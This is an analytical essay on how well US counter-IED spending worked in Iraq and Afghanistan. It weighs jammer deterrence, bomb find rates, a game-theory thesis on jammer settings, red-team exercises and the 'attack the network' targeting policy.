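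A fairer test is whether the switch from radio left bombers worse off. It probably did, since they used radio for most of their bombs when they had a free choice. A command wire takes time to hide and keeps the bomber in a place that troops can trace. A victim-operated bomb avoids that risk, but a farmer's truck can set it off as well as a military convoy, and killing local people may reduce support for the insurgents.

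Crude bombs could work very well, so Shachtman gave the jammers too much credit when he told WBEZ that they had forced Iraqi insurgents back to "Wile E. Coyote levels" of technology, after the cartoon animal whose traps never work. According to JIEDDO, command-wire and suicide bombs were the most lethal kinds in Afghanistan in 2008 and caused disproportionately many coalition casualties for the number of attacks. With both, as with a radio trigger, a person chooses the target and the moment. A bomber who uses a wire instead of a radio mainly loses the safe distance. The casualties may also partly reflect skill, if only the more capable bombers went to the trouble of laying a wire.

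If giving up radio triggers hurt insurgents, it probably did so more by adding risk than by adding expense. Shell reports that IEDs became cheaper over the two wars while jammers, armour and mine detectors became more expensive. He does not break down the cost by type of trigger, so his figures don't show how much money a bomber saved or lost by giving up radio. But since IEDs became cheaper overall, $17 billion worth of jammers is unlikely to have made bombing unaffordable.

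The defenders also had to keep paying for jammers after most bombers had given up radio triggers. If the troops took the jammers off their vehicles, the bombers could go back to radio, which they preferred. A jammer may look like a waste of money at this stage because it has few signals left to block. The number of radio-controlled bombs it stops is a poor guide to its value, since that number is lowest when the jammer has deterred nearly everyone from using them.

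## Did the share of bombs found go down?

To judge whether the defenders were losing overall, it is better to look at the share of all bombs that troops found before detonation, because the record of a single countermeasure, such as the jammer, is not enough. That share should have fallen if bomb makers adapted faster than searchers improved.

The fullest evidence comes from *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018), which uses declassified US military records of 94,679 events in Afghanistan between January 2006 and November 2014. The records give each event's location to within several metres and its time to within an hour, and distinguish bombs that exploded from bombs that troops dealt with before they exploded.

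### What counts as a found bomb

The events consist of 36,681 explosions, 43,420 bombs that troops found in place and neutralised, and 14,578 discoveries of bombs or bomb materials in caches. The share of bombs found depends on whether the cache discoveries are included.

| What the total includes | Found | Exploded | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs in position only | 43,420 | 36,681 | 54% |
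| Bombs in position and stores | 57,998 | 36,681 | 61% |

The relevant figure for route clearance is 54 per cent. Stores are not in the road, so finding one doesn't test a patrol's detectors, and an army could raise the 61 per cent figure by raiding more houses without getting any better at searching roads. The count of stores is also crude, because a hoard with parts for fifty bombs and a single bomb in a shed each count as one discovery.

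Neither figure includes bombs that nobody recorded. *Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan* (Military.com, 2010) cites JIEDDO data for spring 2010, in which nearly half of all incidents were explosions. That is close to the share in the table, but JIEDDO added that a "significant number" of bombs may have neither exploded nor been found. Suppose insurgents plant 100 bombs. If 40 explode, troops find 40 and nobody notices the other 20, the recorded find rate is 50 per cent. If troops with a better detector then find ten of those 20, the rate rises to 56 per cent, but 40 bombs still explode.

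### Nine years of Afghan records

Trebbi and colleagues used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to test whether the chance of an explosion changed over time. Their simplest model is:

probability of explosion = β × years since January 2006 + place effect + month effect

The number of interest is β, the yearly change in the probability. The place effect accounts for some areas being more dangerous than others throughout the war. The month effect accounts for the seasons, because bombs were less effective in winter, when most full-time fighters left for Pakistan.

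For bombs in position, β was 0.002, meaning the share that exploded rose by 0.2 percentage points a year. The rise over the whole period was just under two points, with a margin of error from a fall of about two points to a rise of about five. Clearance may therefore have improved slightly, but a large improvement is very unlikely.

The paper also includes a logistic regression, a common alternative for outcomes that can only be yes or no. One version implies that the chance of an explosion rose from 37 per cent in 2006 to 40 per cent in 2014, a statistically significant increase. (This version evidently counts stores, since it uses all 94,679 events, although a note in the paper labels it the other way round. Leaving the stores out hardly changes the trend, which remains significant.) This is weak evidence that clearance got worse, because the linear model gives about the same increase for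 the same events, 0.4 percentage points a year, but with a margin of error that includes zero. That margin is wider because the linear model allows for the outcomes of bombs in the same area being related, which the logistic model apparently does not. The wider margin is more believable, since a cell that builds one good bomb will probably build several.

They also averaged the outcomes by district and week, and found no clear trend in the basic version of this test. When they add an effect for each year, the share of bombs that exploded rises significantly, but that version is harder to interpret because the yearly effects absorb differences between years.

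The records probably miss some explosions that nobody saw and some that hit civilians. Trebbi and colleagues assume that these gaps stayed the same over time, but they expect that, if anything, reporting improved. Better reporting would add explosions to the records and lower the recorded share of bombs found, so if that share held steady, the true share may have risen somewhat. They mention this bias as a reason to find their result surprising, but it also weakens the claim that searchers made no progress.

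The published version's *Appendix for Insurgent Learning* considers whether Afghan forces reported fewer events in later years, but dismisses the problem because the analysis uses only shares, not totals. That is right only if finds and explosions were equally likely to go unreported. Afghan police might well have reported a bomb that killed a colleague but not one they dug up themselves, which would have lowered the recorded find rate as they took over more of the fighting.

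### Shell's higher figures

Shell reports an increase from 40 to 60 per cent in both wars, which is far larger than the margin of error of the Afghan estimates. However, Shell's account covers a different period, from the earliest months of each war to the end of 2011. By the logistic estimate, troops in Afghanistan were already finding 63 per cent of bombs in 2006, with stores included, so any large improvement there could have come earlier. A change in counting might also explain part of the increase, because adding the stores raises the Afghan figure by seven points. Shell gives only percentages, not the counts behind them, so this can't be checked.

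Coalition troops could also have become better at finding bombs until 2011, and the gain could have disappeared by 2014 as less well-equipped Afghan forces replaced them. Comparing the two forces' find rates would test this, but the records identify the force involved only when a bomb exploded. Trebbi and colleagues conclude that bombs were no less likely to explode in the middle of the period than at the start, which counts against a large temporary gain.

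There is less evidence for Iraq. Oates put the share found at about 50 per cent since 2004 and did not mention a rise. Shell's figures are more favourable. Neither man described a decline.

### The harm each bomb did

The records also cover whether an explosion killed or wounded anyone. For coalition forces, one of Trebbi and colleagues' models implies that if 30 per cent of explosions did so in 2006, 32.5 per cent did in 2014, a difference within the margin of error. In another model, the increase is about five points and borderline significant. Neither model shows the fall that nearly nine years of better armour should have produced.

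Counting all targets together would make the results look much worse, because the overall casualty rate rose steeply while the rate for coalition troops hardly changed. The overall rate rose because, from 2010, insurgents hit fewer coalition troops and more Afghan ones, who generally travelled in ordinary pickup trucks. About half of the explosions against Afghan army units with coalition support caused casualties, compared with about three-quarters of those against units without it.

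Commanders often cited the number of attacks per casualty. By Shell's figures, this rose from five to 20 in Iraq but fell from 14 to 11 in Afghanistan through 2010. Better searching can explain only part of the improvement in Iraq. If troops find 60 per cent of bombs instead of 40, the share that explode falls from 60 to 40 per cent, and the number of attacks per casualty rises from five to 7.5. The rest of the improvement would have to come from explosions that did less harm, because of armour, weaker bombs or something else.

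In Afghanistan the same improvement in searching would have raised the number from 14 to 21. It fell to 11 instead, so if Shell's figures are comparable with each other, each explosion must have become almost twice as harmful. Carr (2011), a Marine engineer officer who had worked on counter-IED operations in Iraq, gives a possible reason in *Defeating the IED*, which says that the heavily armoured vehicles from Iraq were of little use on Afghanistan's rough terrain. Such an increase in harm does not fit easily with the steady casualty rate in the military records, but Shell's figures and those records may define an attack or a casualty differently.

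Carr also doubted that attacks per casualty was a good measure of success. Many things besides equipment affect it, including whether local people tolerate the bombers. And an enemy who plants enough extra bombs can inflict as many casualties as before, or more, even as the ratio improves.

*Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* (2010), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that bombs wounded 18 American soldiers in Afghanistan in September 2008, 179 in September 2009 and 388 in September 2010. The find rate and the harm per explosion changed far less over that time, but there were far more bombs. There were also more soldiers for them to hit, which is why Carr wanted analysts to adjust such figures for troop numbers.

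### What would have happened without the spending?

A flat find rate could mean that the new equipment was useless, or that it worked until insurgents adapted. Trebbi and colleagues favour the second explanation but acknowledge that they "infer this indirectly". They spent more than two years trying to get data on the countermeasures declassified and concluded that the subject was too sensitive. Without that data, they could not check whether the find rate jumped when a new detector arrived and fell again as bomb makers adapted. Muthukrishnan (2019) reports this pattern in *Insurgent_Learning_Capstone*, but a student project is weak evidence for such an important point.

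Their case that insurgents learned therefore rests mainly on examples of equipment that worked at first, such as a Canadian armoured vehicle that could withstand a single anti-tank mine, which the Taliban countered by stacking several. These examples make it hard to believe that the equipment was useless from the start, but they do not show how much of its benefit insurgents cancelled out.

The searchers' job may also have become harder for reasons unrelated to the bombs. As more troops arrived, more vehicles used the roads, and heavier traffic sets off more bombs before a patrol can find them. The regressions control for differences between places but not for changes in traffic, so searchers could have been improving just fast enough to offset its effect.

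For the journal version, Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2020), in *Insurgent Learning*, added a mathematical model of how the two sides learn. Each side divides a fixed budget between two periods. In the second period it also benefits from what it learned from its opponent's earlier effort. The bombers' effectiveness is their capability divided by the combined capability of both sides. By the proof in the appendix, it stays level from one period to the next only if:

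ρ / γ = (G / I)²

Here *G* is the government's budget and *I* is the insurgents' budget, while ρ is how much the government learns from each unit of the insurgents' effort and γ is how much the insurgents learn from each unit of the government's. For the rate to stay level with equal budgets, both sides would have to learn equally well. If the government's budget were ten times as large, it would have to learn a hundred times as well as the insurgents. Learning on both sides can therefore produce a level rate, but only in a special case that the model gives no reason to expect.

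To estimate what the spending achieved, Trebbi and colleagues compared coalition troops with the Afghan police, whose equipment changed little. Explosions that hit the police became more likely to cause casualties over the years. If coalition troops had experienced the same trend, another 849 attacks would have killed or wounded someone. That is about one in 18 of the roughly 15,500 explosions that hit coalition targets.

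The police are an imperfect comparison, because insurgents fought both forces at once. A bomb large enough to defeat coalition armour does even more damage to a police pickup. If the coalition had not brought the armour, insurgents might not have built such large bombs, and police casualties might have risen less. In that case 849 is too high. But the estimate covers only the harm done by bombs that exploded, so it leaves out any explosions that better detectors and jammers prevented. It also excludes the benefit of protection that coalition troops already had in 2006.

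Trebbi and colleagues estimate that the technology cost $80 billion or more, or about $94 million for each attack avoided. Valuing each casualty at $10 million, they calculate a return of 10 per cent, or 15 per cent if each attack would have harmed one and a half soldiers on average. They describe these figures as conjectures. Counting a wounded soldier the same as a dead one exaggerates the benefit. However, the cost may also be too high, because the $80 billion seems to include spending in Iraq, while all 849 attacks are in Afghanistan. Elsewhere they give $4 billion a year for research and development and $50 billion for vehicles in both wars, which adds up to roughly the same total.

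Shell instead compares the price of a $265 bomb with that of a $525,000 vehicle. Even if insurgents needed 20 bombs to cause one casualty, the bombs would cost them $5,300, about 1 per cent of the price of the vehicle. This comparison is a poor test of whether the vehicle was worth buying, which depends on how many of its crew would have died without it.

A company with a jailbreak filter can answer part of this question more easily by running the same attacks on the same model with the filter on and off. It still cannot observe what attackers would have tried if there had never been a filter.

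### What the Pentagon measured

The Pentagon had the secret data that Trebbi and colleagues lacked, but it did not produce a reliable answer either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated JIEDDO several times. The office's *Warfighter Support* (2010) concluded that JIEDDO had no reliable way to measure its overall effect, although Congress had given it more than $17 billion, not counting the $22.7 billion that the Pentagon had devoted to mine-resistant vehicles.

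JIEDDO mostly measured its own activity, such as how quickly it responded to urgent requests from the field. Its officials told the auditors that they could not establish a statistical link between their work and trends in bomb attacks. Troops in combat had more urgent priorities than collecting data, and JIEDDO often rushed equipment to them without planning how to evaluate it.

A general in Iraq asked the Institute for Defense Analyses to compare the number of IED incidents before and after the introduction of a measure that JIEDDO hoped would reduce attacks. The institute found that incidents had increased where troops were using the measure. JIEDDO did not analyse the data, and officials told the auditors this was because the data would not demonstrate effectiveness.

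The increase does not prove that the measure failed. Commanders may have used the measure in places where attacks were already rising, or it may have helped troops find bombs that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. A proper analysis could have checked both explanations, but JIEDDO ignored unfavourable results, which made it harder to find out which of its projects worked.

Two years later, little had improved. JIEDDO had included performance measures in its plan for 2009–2010 but dropped them because it decided they were not relevant to its goals, according to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012). GAO recommended that JIEDDO adopt adequate measures of effectiveness and use the results to adjust its work. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as "not implemented", after the Pentagon had moved JIEDDO's successor into another agency.

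Carr thought the auditors were blaming the wrong people. The Pentagon had told JIEDDO to defeat the IED "as a weapon of strategic influence", which he compared to an order to make insurgents stop using AK-47s. Nobody could measure progress towards such a vague goal. He would have asked JIEDDO to make vehicles and bases less vulnerable and to get better at finding the bombers' networks. His criticism of the goal is fair, but JIEDDO should still have evaluated individual projects, for example by checking whether patrols with a new detector found more bombs than patrols without it.

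### Degraded, offset or level?

The Afghan find rate is best described as level between 2006 and 2014. It would be too strong to say that the overall rate degraded, though many individual countermeasures did. The logistic models point to a small decline in clearance, whether or not stores are included, and so do some of the district models. In the other models, the trend cannot be distinguished from zero.

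"Offset" implies that the defenders' equipment improved but the bombers' adaptations cancelled out the gains. This is probably much of the explanation, since it is hard to see how so many new detectors could have made no difference from the day they arrived. But it is an inference, and heavier traffic or better reporting of explosions could also have hidden some progress.

If the countermeasures were useless, the coalition could have stopped buying them and still found the same share of bombs, but if insurgents were offsetting real gains, the share would have fallen. The coalition never stopped buying them, and the experience of the Afghan police is only a rough guide to what would have happened.

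## Why does a defence fitted to past attacks look better than it is?

Defenders who cannot stop every attack must choose which to stop, and the obvious guide is the record of recent attacks. The coalition in Iraq set its jammers this way. *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* (Atkinson, 2007) describes a spreadsheet in Baghdad that listed the radio signals insurgents had used, which took weeks to turn into new jammer settings.

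Even an up-to-date record of past attacks can mislead a defender. *Risk of Using Past to Predict Future* (Dayton, 2009), a Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis by a US Army major, models jamming as a two-player game and measures how far a defender goes wrong by trusting the record.

### A game with 15 triggers

The attacker chooses one of 15 types of radio trigger, each with a damage score between 1 and 1.5. The defender chooses a jammer setting, but the jammer's power is limited, so every setting blocks some types and leaves others open. If the setting blocks the chosen trigger, the attacker scores zero. Otherwise the attacker gets the trigger's full damage score. This is a *zero-sum game*, because whatever one side gains the other loses.

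A smaller version of the problem shows how to solve it. Suppose there are only two triggers, a weak one that does damage of 1 and a strong one that does 1.5, and the defender can block only one. If the defender always blocks the strong trigger, the attacker will use the weak one and do damage of 1 every time. Always blocking the weak trigger is worse, because the attacker will then do 1.5 every time.

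The defender does better with a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing at random with a fixed probability for each option. If the defender blocks the strong trigger 60 per cent of the time and the weak one 40 per cent, the weak trigger does average damage of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the strong one 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The attacker can also guarantee average damage of 0.6 by using the weak trigger 60 per cent of the time and the strong one 40 per cent. This average, which each side can secure whatever the other does, is the *value* of the game.

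In Dayton's game the value is 0.463. The attacker's best mix uses all 15 triggers, some much more often than others.

### What the defender expects and what happens

Dayton then simulated a defender who does not randomise against an attacker who always uses the best mix. The defender observes a number of attacks, counts how often each trigger appears, and picks the single setting that would have allowed the least damage from those attacks. Dayton repeated this between 25 and 6,400 times for each sample size and averaged the results.

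| Attacks observed | Damage the defender expects | Damage the defender suffers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.592 |
| 20 | 0.185 | 0.518 |
| 40 | 0.271 | 0.489 |
| 80 | 0.328 | 0.477 |
| 160 | 0.378 | 0.470 |

After 10 attacks, the defender suffers about seven times the damage it expected. The cause is overfitting, which means fitting a choice too closely to the accidents of a small sample. Ten attacks can include at most 10 of the 15 triggers, so the defender has no reason to block the others and expects no damage from them. Adaptation plays no part, because the attacker never reacts to the defender in this simulation.

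The errors do not cancel out over many samples. The attacker's best mix is by definition the one that causes the most damage, 0.463, when the defender knows the mix and chooses the best setting against it. The mix in a sample usually differs somewhat and is never harder to defend against, so the defender never expects damage above 0.463. But no setting can reduce the average damage from the attacker's actual mix below 0.463.

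*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. In one example, three options are all worth zero, but their estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The option that looks best then appears to be worth 0.85 on average. A developer who tunes a jailbreak filter on a list of known attacks and then tests it on the same list can overestimate the filter in the same way.

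With more data, the defender's choice of setting improves much sooner than the forecast of damage. After 40 attacks, the defender suffers only about 6 per cent more damage than the value of the game but expects over 40 per cent less. After 160, the choice is nearly as good as it can be, but the forecast is still about a fifth below the actual damage. Past attacks may therefore be a decent basis for choosing a setting but a poor one for predicting how well it will work.

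### One sample of 40 attacks

Dayton gives one sample of 40 attacks in full. The defender's chosen setting blocks eight triggers and leaves seven open. Three of the seven never appeared in the sample. The other four accounted for ten attacks: one with a trigger worth 1, four with triggers worth 1.4 and five with a trigger worth 1.5. The defender accepted these because the jammer could not cover everything, and the trigger worth 1.5 takes more of its capacity to block than any other. The expected damage per attack is:

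(1 × 1 + 4 × 1.4 + 5 × 1.5) / 40 = 0.35

Against the attacker's actual mix, the same setting allows about 0.48. Roughly two-thirds of the difference comes from the three triggers the defender had never seen, which make up about 8 per cent of the mix. Most of the rest is because the trigger worth 1.5 appeared, by chance, less often in the sample than in the mix.

Even the 0.48 figure holds only if the attacker keeps using all 15 triggers. An attacker who learned the setting could use only the open trigger worth 1.5 and do 1.5 damage every time, more than four times what the defender expected. Dayton does not calculate this, but it follows from the thesis's table. A different fixed setting would not solve the problem, because every setting leaves at least one trigger open and even the weakest is worth 1. An attacker who knows the setting can therefore always do at least 1 damage, more than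 twice the value of the game.

### Why randomising helps

Dayton recommends that the defender choose settings at random, in proportions calculated from the game. The attacker can know these proportions but must not know which setting is in use. To keep the average damage to 0.463, the defender can leave the trigger worth 1.5 open about 31 per cent of the time, and each of those worth 1 open about 46 per cent of the time. This guarantee covers only the average, so a particular bomb may still get through.

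Randomising also protects against planted data. A defender who relies on recent attacks lets the attacker influence the defence. In Dayton's example, insurgents use a single weak trigger for two months, wait for the defender to concentrate on it, and then switch to a much more damaging one. Dayton calls this extreme and very unlikely, and the insurgents would have to give up a lot of damage while they waited. But on the thesis's numbers, they could still do slightly more damage than they could against a defender who randomised. Even if their bombs did nothing for two months, damage of 1.5 in the third would bring the average to 0.5. The plan would work less well against a sensible defender, who would use the jammer's spare capacity to block other triggers.

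A randomising defender ignores the planted data, because the proportions depend on which triggers exist and how much harm they do. But this approach has a drawback that Dayton overlooks. Dayton claims that the defender does even better if the attacker departs from the best mix, but in the thesis's main example the average damage stays at 0.463. The attacker's best mix includes all 15 triggers, so each must do equally well against the randomised defence. Otherwise the attacker would drop the worse ones. If insurgents had only one trigger left, the randomising defender would still suffer 0.463, while a defender who relied on recent attacks could block it every time. Recent attacks are therefore a better guide when the attacker cannot easily switch.

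Randomising is also difficult if new settings take weeks to reach the troops, because the attacker may work out the current setting before the next one arrives. Lin and Washburn's *The Effect of Decoys in IED Warfare* (2010) studies a case where the defender can switch more discreetly. A commander has camera towers in two towns but not enough operators for both, and people outside cannot see whether anyone is watching the screens.

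In their model, an undetected attack is worth 1 to the insurgents and a detected one costs them *r*. They stop attacking if the chance of detection is higher than:

1 / (1 + *r*)

If insurgents lose three times as much from a detected attack as they gain from an undetected one, for example, they stop attacking once the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent. Insurgents in the poorly watched town eventually notice and attack freely if the commander never moves the operators. Moving the operators at random times forces insurgents who discover that their town's tower is well staffed to pause and guess when to resume. Lin and Washburn find that moving the operators helps unless insurgents lose little from a detected attack and the defender loses a great deal from an undetected one.

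### What the game leaves out

Dayton invented the damage scores and described the data as a mock-up. The thesis assumes that insurgents would not waste a large, elaborate bomb on a short-range trigger, but Dayton knew of no formal data linking triggers to bomb size. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about Iraq. The direction of the errors is more reliable, because the defender expects too little damage and suffers too much under any set of scores, as long as the attacker uses the best mix.

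Real insurgents may not have done so. They had habits and limited supplies, which would make their past attacks a better guide to future ones than in the game. The samples in Iraq were also larger. Atkinson reports hundreds of radio-controlled bombs a month, enough to make the sampling error small for the country as a whole, though it could still matter to a unit that relied on attacks in its own district. By autumn 2007, radio-controlled bombs had fallen to 10 per cent of all IEDs in Iraq, so setting jammers by past attacks must have worked to some extent.

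Real records could omit the attacks that jammers blocked, a different weakness that more data would not fix. In Dayton's simulation, the defender sees every attack, including those that a jammer would block. But the House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008) points out that troops may not know when a jammer has worked. A defender who trusted the record might therefore stop blocking a trigger that was still in use.

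The game also has a fixed list of triggers. Magnuson, in *Hidden enemies*, put the number of ways to detonate a roadside bomb at 90, many more than Dayton's 15 common radio triggers. Randomising provides no guarantee against a trigger outside the list, and if none of the settings block that trigger, the attacker gets its full score every time.

Finally, each side in the game makes one choice without seeing the other's, and neither side learns or waits for new equipment. In a longer contest, where both sides keep adjusting, Lin and Washburn expect the side with better information to have the advantage. Dehnie, Ghanadan and Guan (2011) also used game theory to divide limited jamming power against an attacker who switches triggers, but with several jammers in a network.

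### Inventing the next bomb

The Pentagon tried to anticipate attacks that were not yet on record. Atkinson reports that in 2006 scientific "red teams", which played the enemy, began building bombs that insurgents might build, while "blue teams" worked out how to defeat them. The Pentagon also recruited 100 cadets and midshipmen from the military academies as substitute bomb makers and asked them to find as many ways as they could to operate a switch from a distance, using simple, cheap materials that anyone could get.

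Students were a sensible choice because insurgents did not need an engineer's training either. Such a team can add triggers to the defender's list before anyone has used them in an attack, but it cannot show how likely insurgents are to use each one. The defender still has to decide what to leave unblocked.

Lin and Washburn did a similar exercise on paper for JIEDDO. They considered insurgents who plant fake bombs to delay clearance patrols, as armies did with fake anti-tank mines in the Second World War. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had occasionally used fakes, usually to set up an attack on the troops who stopped, but nobody had seen them use fakes systematically to cause delay.

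In the model, insurgents appear to do best with either no fakes or enough to overwhelm the patrols. In one example, fakes are not worth using if they cost a third as much as real bombs. If they cost a quarter as much, the insurgents' best plan is to spend half their budget on them, which raises the damage from 0.08 to 0.10. The costs are arbitrary, but a small change in them switches the best plan from one extreme to the other. A defender who waited for fakes to become gradually more common might therefore get no warning.

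In 2016 the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, launched Improv, a project that invited outsiders to show how everyday technology could become a security threat (DARPA, 2016). The project covered much more than roadside bombs. Outsiders may notice possibilities that military engineers miss, but they too can only suggest what they think of.

It is hard to tell how much these exercises helped. Atkinson does not mention any bomb that the red teams or the cadets thought of before insurgents used it. A good prediction might also be hard to recognise afterwards if the resulting defence deterred insurgents from trying the predicted attack.

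## What did "attack the network" change?

"Attack the network" aimed to stop people from building and planting bombs, whatever triggers they used. Even if the red teams had predicted every trigger, troops would still have met bombs on the road. Better detectors raise the share of planted bombs that troops find, whereas arrests and seizures should lower the number planted. The find rate doesn't measure that number, so the test of the policy is whether it led insurgents to plant fewer bombs.

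Early countermeasures did little to the bombers themselves, who could plant another bomb even when a jammer worked. The House Armed Services Committee concluded in November 2008 that relying on such defences alone had let insurgents in Iraq make and plant bombs "with relative impunity". In July 2005, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, had proposed a special cell to target bombers, but the first attempts were slow and erratic. According to Atkinson, attacking the network became the overarching policy only in the year before October 2007.

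### From a bomb to a suspect

U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Attack the Network* (2011) treats the enemy as a set of nodes, such as people, workshops and bank accounts, connected by links, such as payments and phone calls. Staff officers study the area and the network, then work out what the network needs to function and which of those needs they can attack, by lethal or non-lethal means. The handbook was a guide for commanders, not approved doctrine. It warned that such networks can survive substantial military and political change.

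Its targeting cycle has six steps: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate. Troops identify a suspect, pin down where the suspect is, and capture or kill them. Specialists then examine whatever the troops seized, analysts work out who else it points to, and the results go to the units that can act on them. One raid can therefore supply the targets for the next.

Bombs were another source of leads. The House Armed Services Committee illustrated this with a fictional case in which a clearance team finds a bomb by a guardrail and lifts it with a robotic arm. The bomb explodes, but nobody is hurt. Investigators arrive within 20 minutes, recover a fingerprint from the fragments and match it to a suspected bomb maker in a nearby village.

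Real investigations were rarely so straightforward. By 2007 the Americans had 18 weapons intelligence teams in Iraq collecting evidence from exploded and unexploded bombs. At a laboratory in Baghdad, technicians exposed tape and bomb parts to Super Glue fumes in humid air, which brings out hidden fingerprints. Atkinson reports that they examined 112,000 items in the first seven months of the year and recovered an average of 600 prints a month, or about one for every 27 items. The Pentagon had about a million known Iraqi fingerprints to compare them with, and in June, 17 matches led to the detention of ten suspects and a search for seven more. At the time, insurgents were carrying out roughly 3,000 bomb attacks a month.

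The yield was low, but a single bomb maker may supply many of the people who plant bombs. A print can also be useful without a name, because the same print on two bombs shows that one person handled both. Analysts combined such connections with phone intercepts, surveillance video and spy reports, a method called link analysis. They also tested the copper in armour-piercing bombs to find out where it had been mined. JIEDDO set up the Counter-IED Operations Integration Center (COIC) in Virginia to do this work for units in the field, and by 2008 it was receiving about 170 requests a month.

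Identifying a suspect did not guarantee a conviction. In 2006, only about 20 per cent of cases in some parts of Iraq ended in conviction. A senior intelligence official blamed the troops' inexperience in gathering evidence. Iraqi courts had traditionally relied on confessions, witness statements and photographs. In July 2007, two American experts gave 30 Iraqi judges a 90-minute lesson on fingerprints. The Pentagon also hired 90 retired agents from the FBI and other agencies as field investigators.

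Collecting evidence could conflict with keeping traffic moving, because a clearance team that blew up a bomb where it lay reopened the road sooner but left less to examine. In *The Enduring IED Problem*, Tranchemontagne (2016), a retired US Navy bomb disposal officer, writes that a commander who comes across a bomb can have the troops mark it and drive round it, or close off the area until a disposal team has dealt with the bomb and studied it. Tranchemontagne would put movement first during an invasion and intelligence first during a long occupation.

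### Emplacers and supplies

The Pentagon expected jammers to help catch bombers as well as protect convoys. Its slogan was "Put them back on the wire", because bombers who used wires were easier to catch. By autumn 2007, 40 per cent of the bombs in Iraq used command wires, so the first half of the plan, forcing bombers back to wires, had worked.

Small kill teams of five to eight soldiers hid for hours or days near places where bombs were often planted. Task Force ODIN, a new army unit based in Tikrit, searched northern Iraq from the air with drones, attack helicopters and spotter planes. It eventually averaged 40 to 50 engagements a month. Atkinson reports that a series of operations in northern Iraq raised the number of suspected emplacers killed from 22 a week in autumn 2006 to 71 a week the following spring.

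Seventy-one deaths a week is about 300 a month, or at least six for each of ODIN's engagements, so other units probably caused many of them. It is also unclear how many of the dead were emplacers. From the air, someone clearing a ditch beside a road at night may look like an emplacer.

CounterPunch (2011) quotes the journalist Andrew Cockburn as writing that an insurgent's chance of being killed or hurt while planting a bomb was "close to zero". That may have been true earlier in the war, but it is hard to reconcile with the figures for spring 2007. Insurgents carried out 20,781 roadside bomb attacks in Iraq in the first seven months of that year, or nearly 700 a week. The deaths in the north alone came to about one for every ten attacks nationwide. If only half of the dead were bombers, there was still one bomber killed for every 20 attacks. Several people may help plant one bomb, which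 lowers the risk to each of them, but anyone who planted bombs regularly was in serious danger.

How much attacking the network reduces the number of bombs depends on how easily insurgents can replace the people they lose. Suppose they want to plant 700 bombs a week. They need seven recruits a week if they lose one person for every hundred bombs, and 70 if they lose one for every ten. An insurgency with plenty of volunteers can replace even 70 people a week, but one with too few has to plant fewer bombs or use less skilled people.

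Insurgents in Iraq seem to have kept up their attacks at first. Bomb attacks reached 3,200 in March 2007, although troops were killing far more suspected emplacers than they had the previous autumn. By July the total had fallen to 2,700, a drop of about 16 per cent (Atkinson's article says 8 per cent). The killings may have taken a few months to have an effect, or something else may have caused the fall.

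Troops also tried to cut off supplies. Tranchemontagne lists several ways to do this, including destroying arms caches, clearing unexploded shells, tracing money and regulating the ingredients of homemade explosives, such as ammonium nitrate fertiliser. The effort began badly in Iraq because the coalition failed to secure the old army's munitions. Looters quickly took them, and they became a major source of weapons for the early insurgency.

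Bomb makers also had alternatives to stolen shells. By 2007 they were increasingly making explosives from fertiliser in children's paddling pools and drying them on rooftops. That July, insurgents set off 1,500 pounds of homemade explosive in a culvert north of Baghdad, and the blast threw a 26-ton armoured vehicle 60 feet. *Space–Time Modeling of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency in Iraq* (Braithwaite and Johnson, 2011) notes that many ingredients are also common in farming and paint production, so bomb makers could get round restrictions on commercial explosives. Fertiliser controls also risk false positives, because nearly everyone who buys fertiliser is a farmer.

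### Did bombings in Iraq fall because of it?

Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, then the director of JIEDDO, claimed before Congress in September 2008 that in 18 months the COIC had supported 213 missions that killed or captured 691 "high-value targets". That is about three people per mission and 38 a month. The House Armed Services Committee published the transcript as *Defeating the Improvised Explosive Device (IED) and Other Asymmetric Threats* (2009).

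"Supported" is a broad word, and many of these missions might have gone ahead without the COIC. US Special Operations Command complained that the centre was duplicating its own work against terrorist networks. Another Pentagon study counted 185 separate efforts to attack human networks, with no central coordination. The 691 also included terrorists, insurgents and criminals, and Metz did not say how many of them made or planted bombs. The House Armed Services Committee considered such totals meaningful only if JIEDDO could link them directly to a fall in effective attacks, which it had not done.

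The timing makes that very difficult. Metz's 18 months began around March 2007 and covered most of a period in which two other things changed the war. One was the "surge", in which President George W. Bush sent about 30,000 more soldiers and a new commander, General David Petraeus. Troops moved from large fortified bases into smaller ones among the population and patrolled more on foot. The other was the Sunni Awakening, in which Sunni tribes, and later much of the Sunni insurgency, turned against al-Qaida in Iraq and began working with the Americans. It started in Anbar province in 2006, but most of the fighters who changed sides did so after April 2007.

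American military deaths fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro examined the causes of the fall in violence, using 193,264 military records of violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers. They conclude that both the surge and the Awakening were needed. The Awakening would probably not have spread far enough without American protection, and without the Awakening the surge would probably have ended before it subdued an insurgency at full strength.

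The article does not test whether attacks on insurgent leaders caused the fall. A footnote mentions that some observers, including the journalist Bob Woodward, think they did, but the article focuses on the explanations that dominated the debate, so it neither supports nor rules out a large effect from attacking the network.

The Awakening also made the network easier to attack. According to a Harvard Belfer Center summary of the article, Sunnis who changed sides revealed the identities, locations and methods of those still fighting. If a raid succeeds only because a former insurgent names the bomb maker and enough soldiers are nearby to make the arrest, the informer, the soldiers and the targeting system are all necessary, and it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the success. Commanders elsewhere could copy the targeting system but could not count on having the informers.

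In *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, Minkov and Tikuisis use the same kind of military records and find that violence had generally peaked before the surge. If they are right, something else must have started the decline. Targeting is one candidate. Woodward, quoted in The Nation's *Lethal High-Tech Counterinsurgency in Iraq*, says a series of top-secret operations to find and kill key insurgents began in about May 2006.

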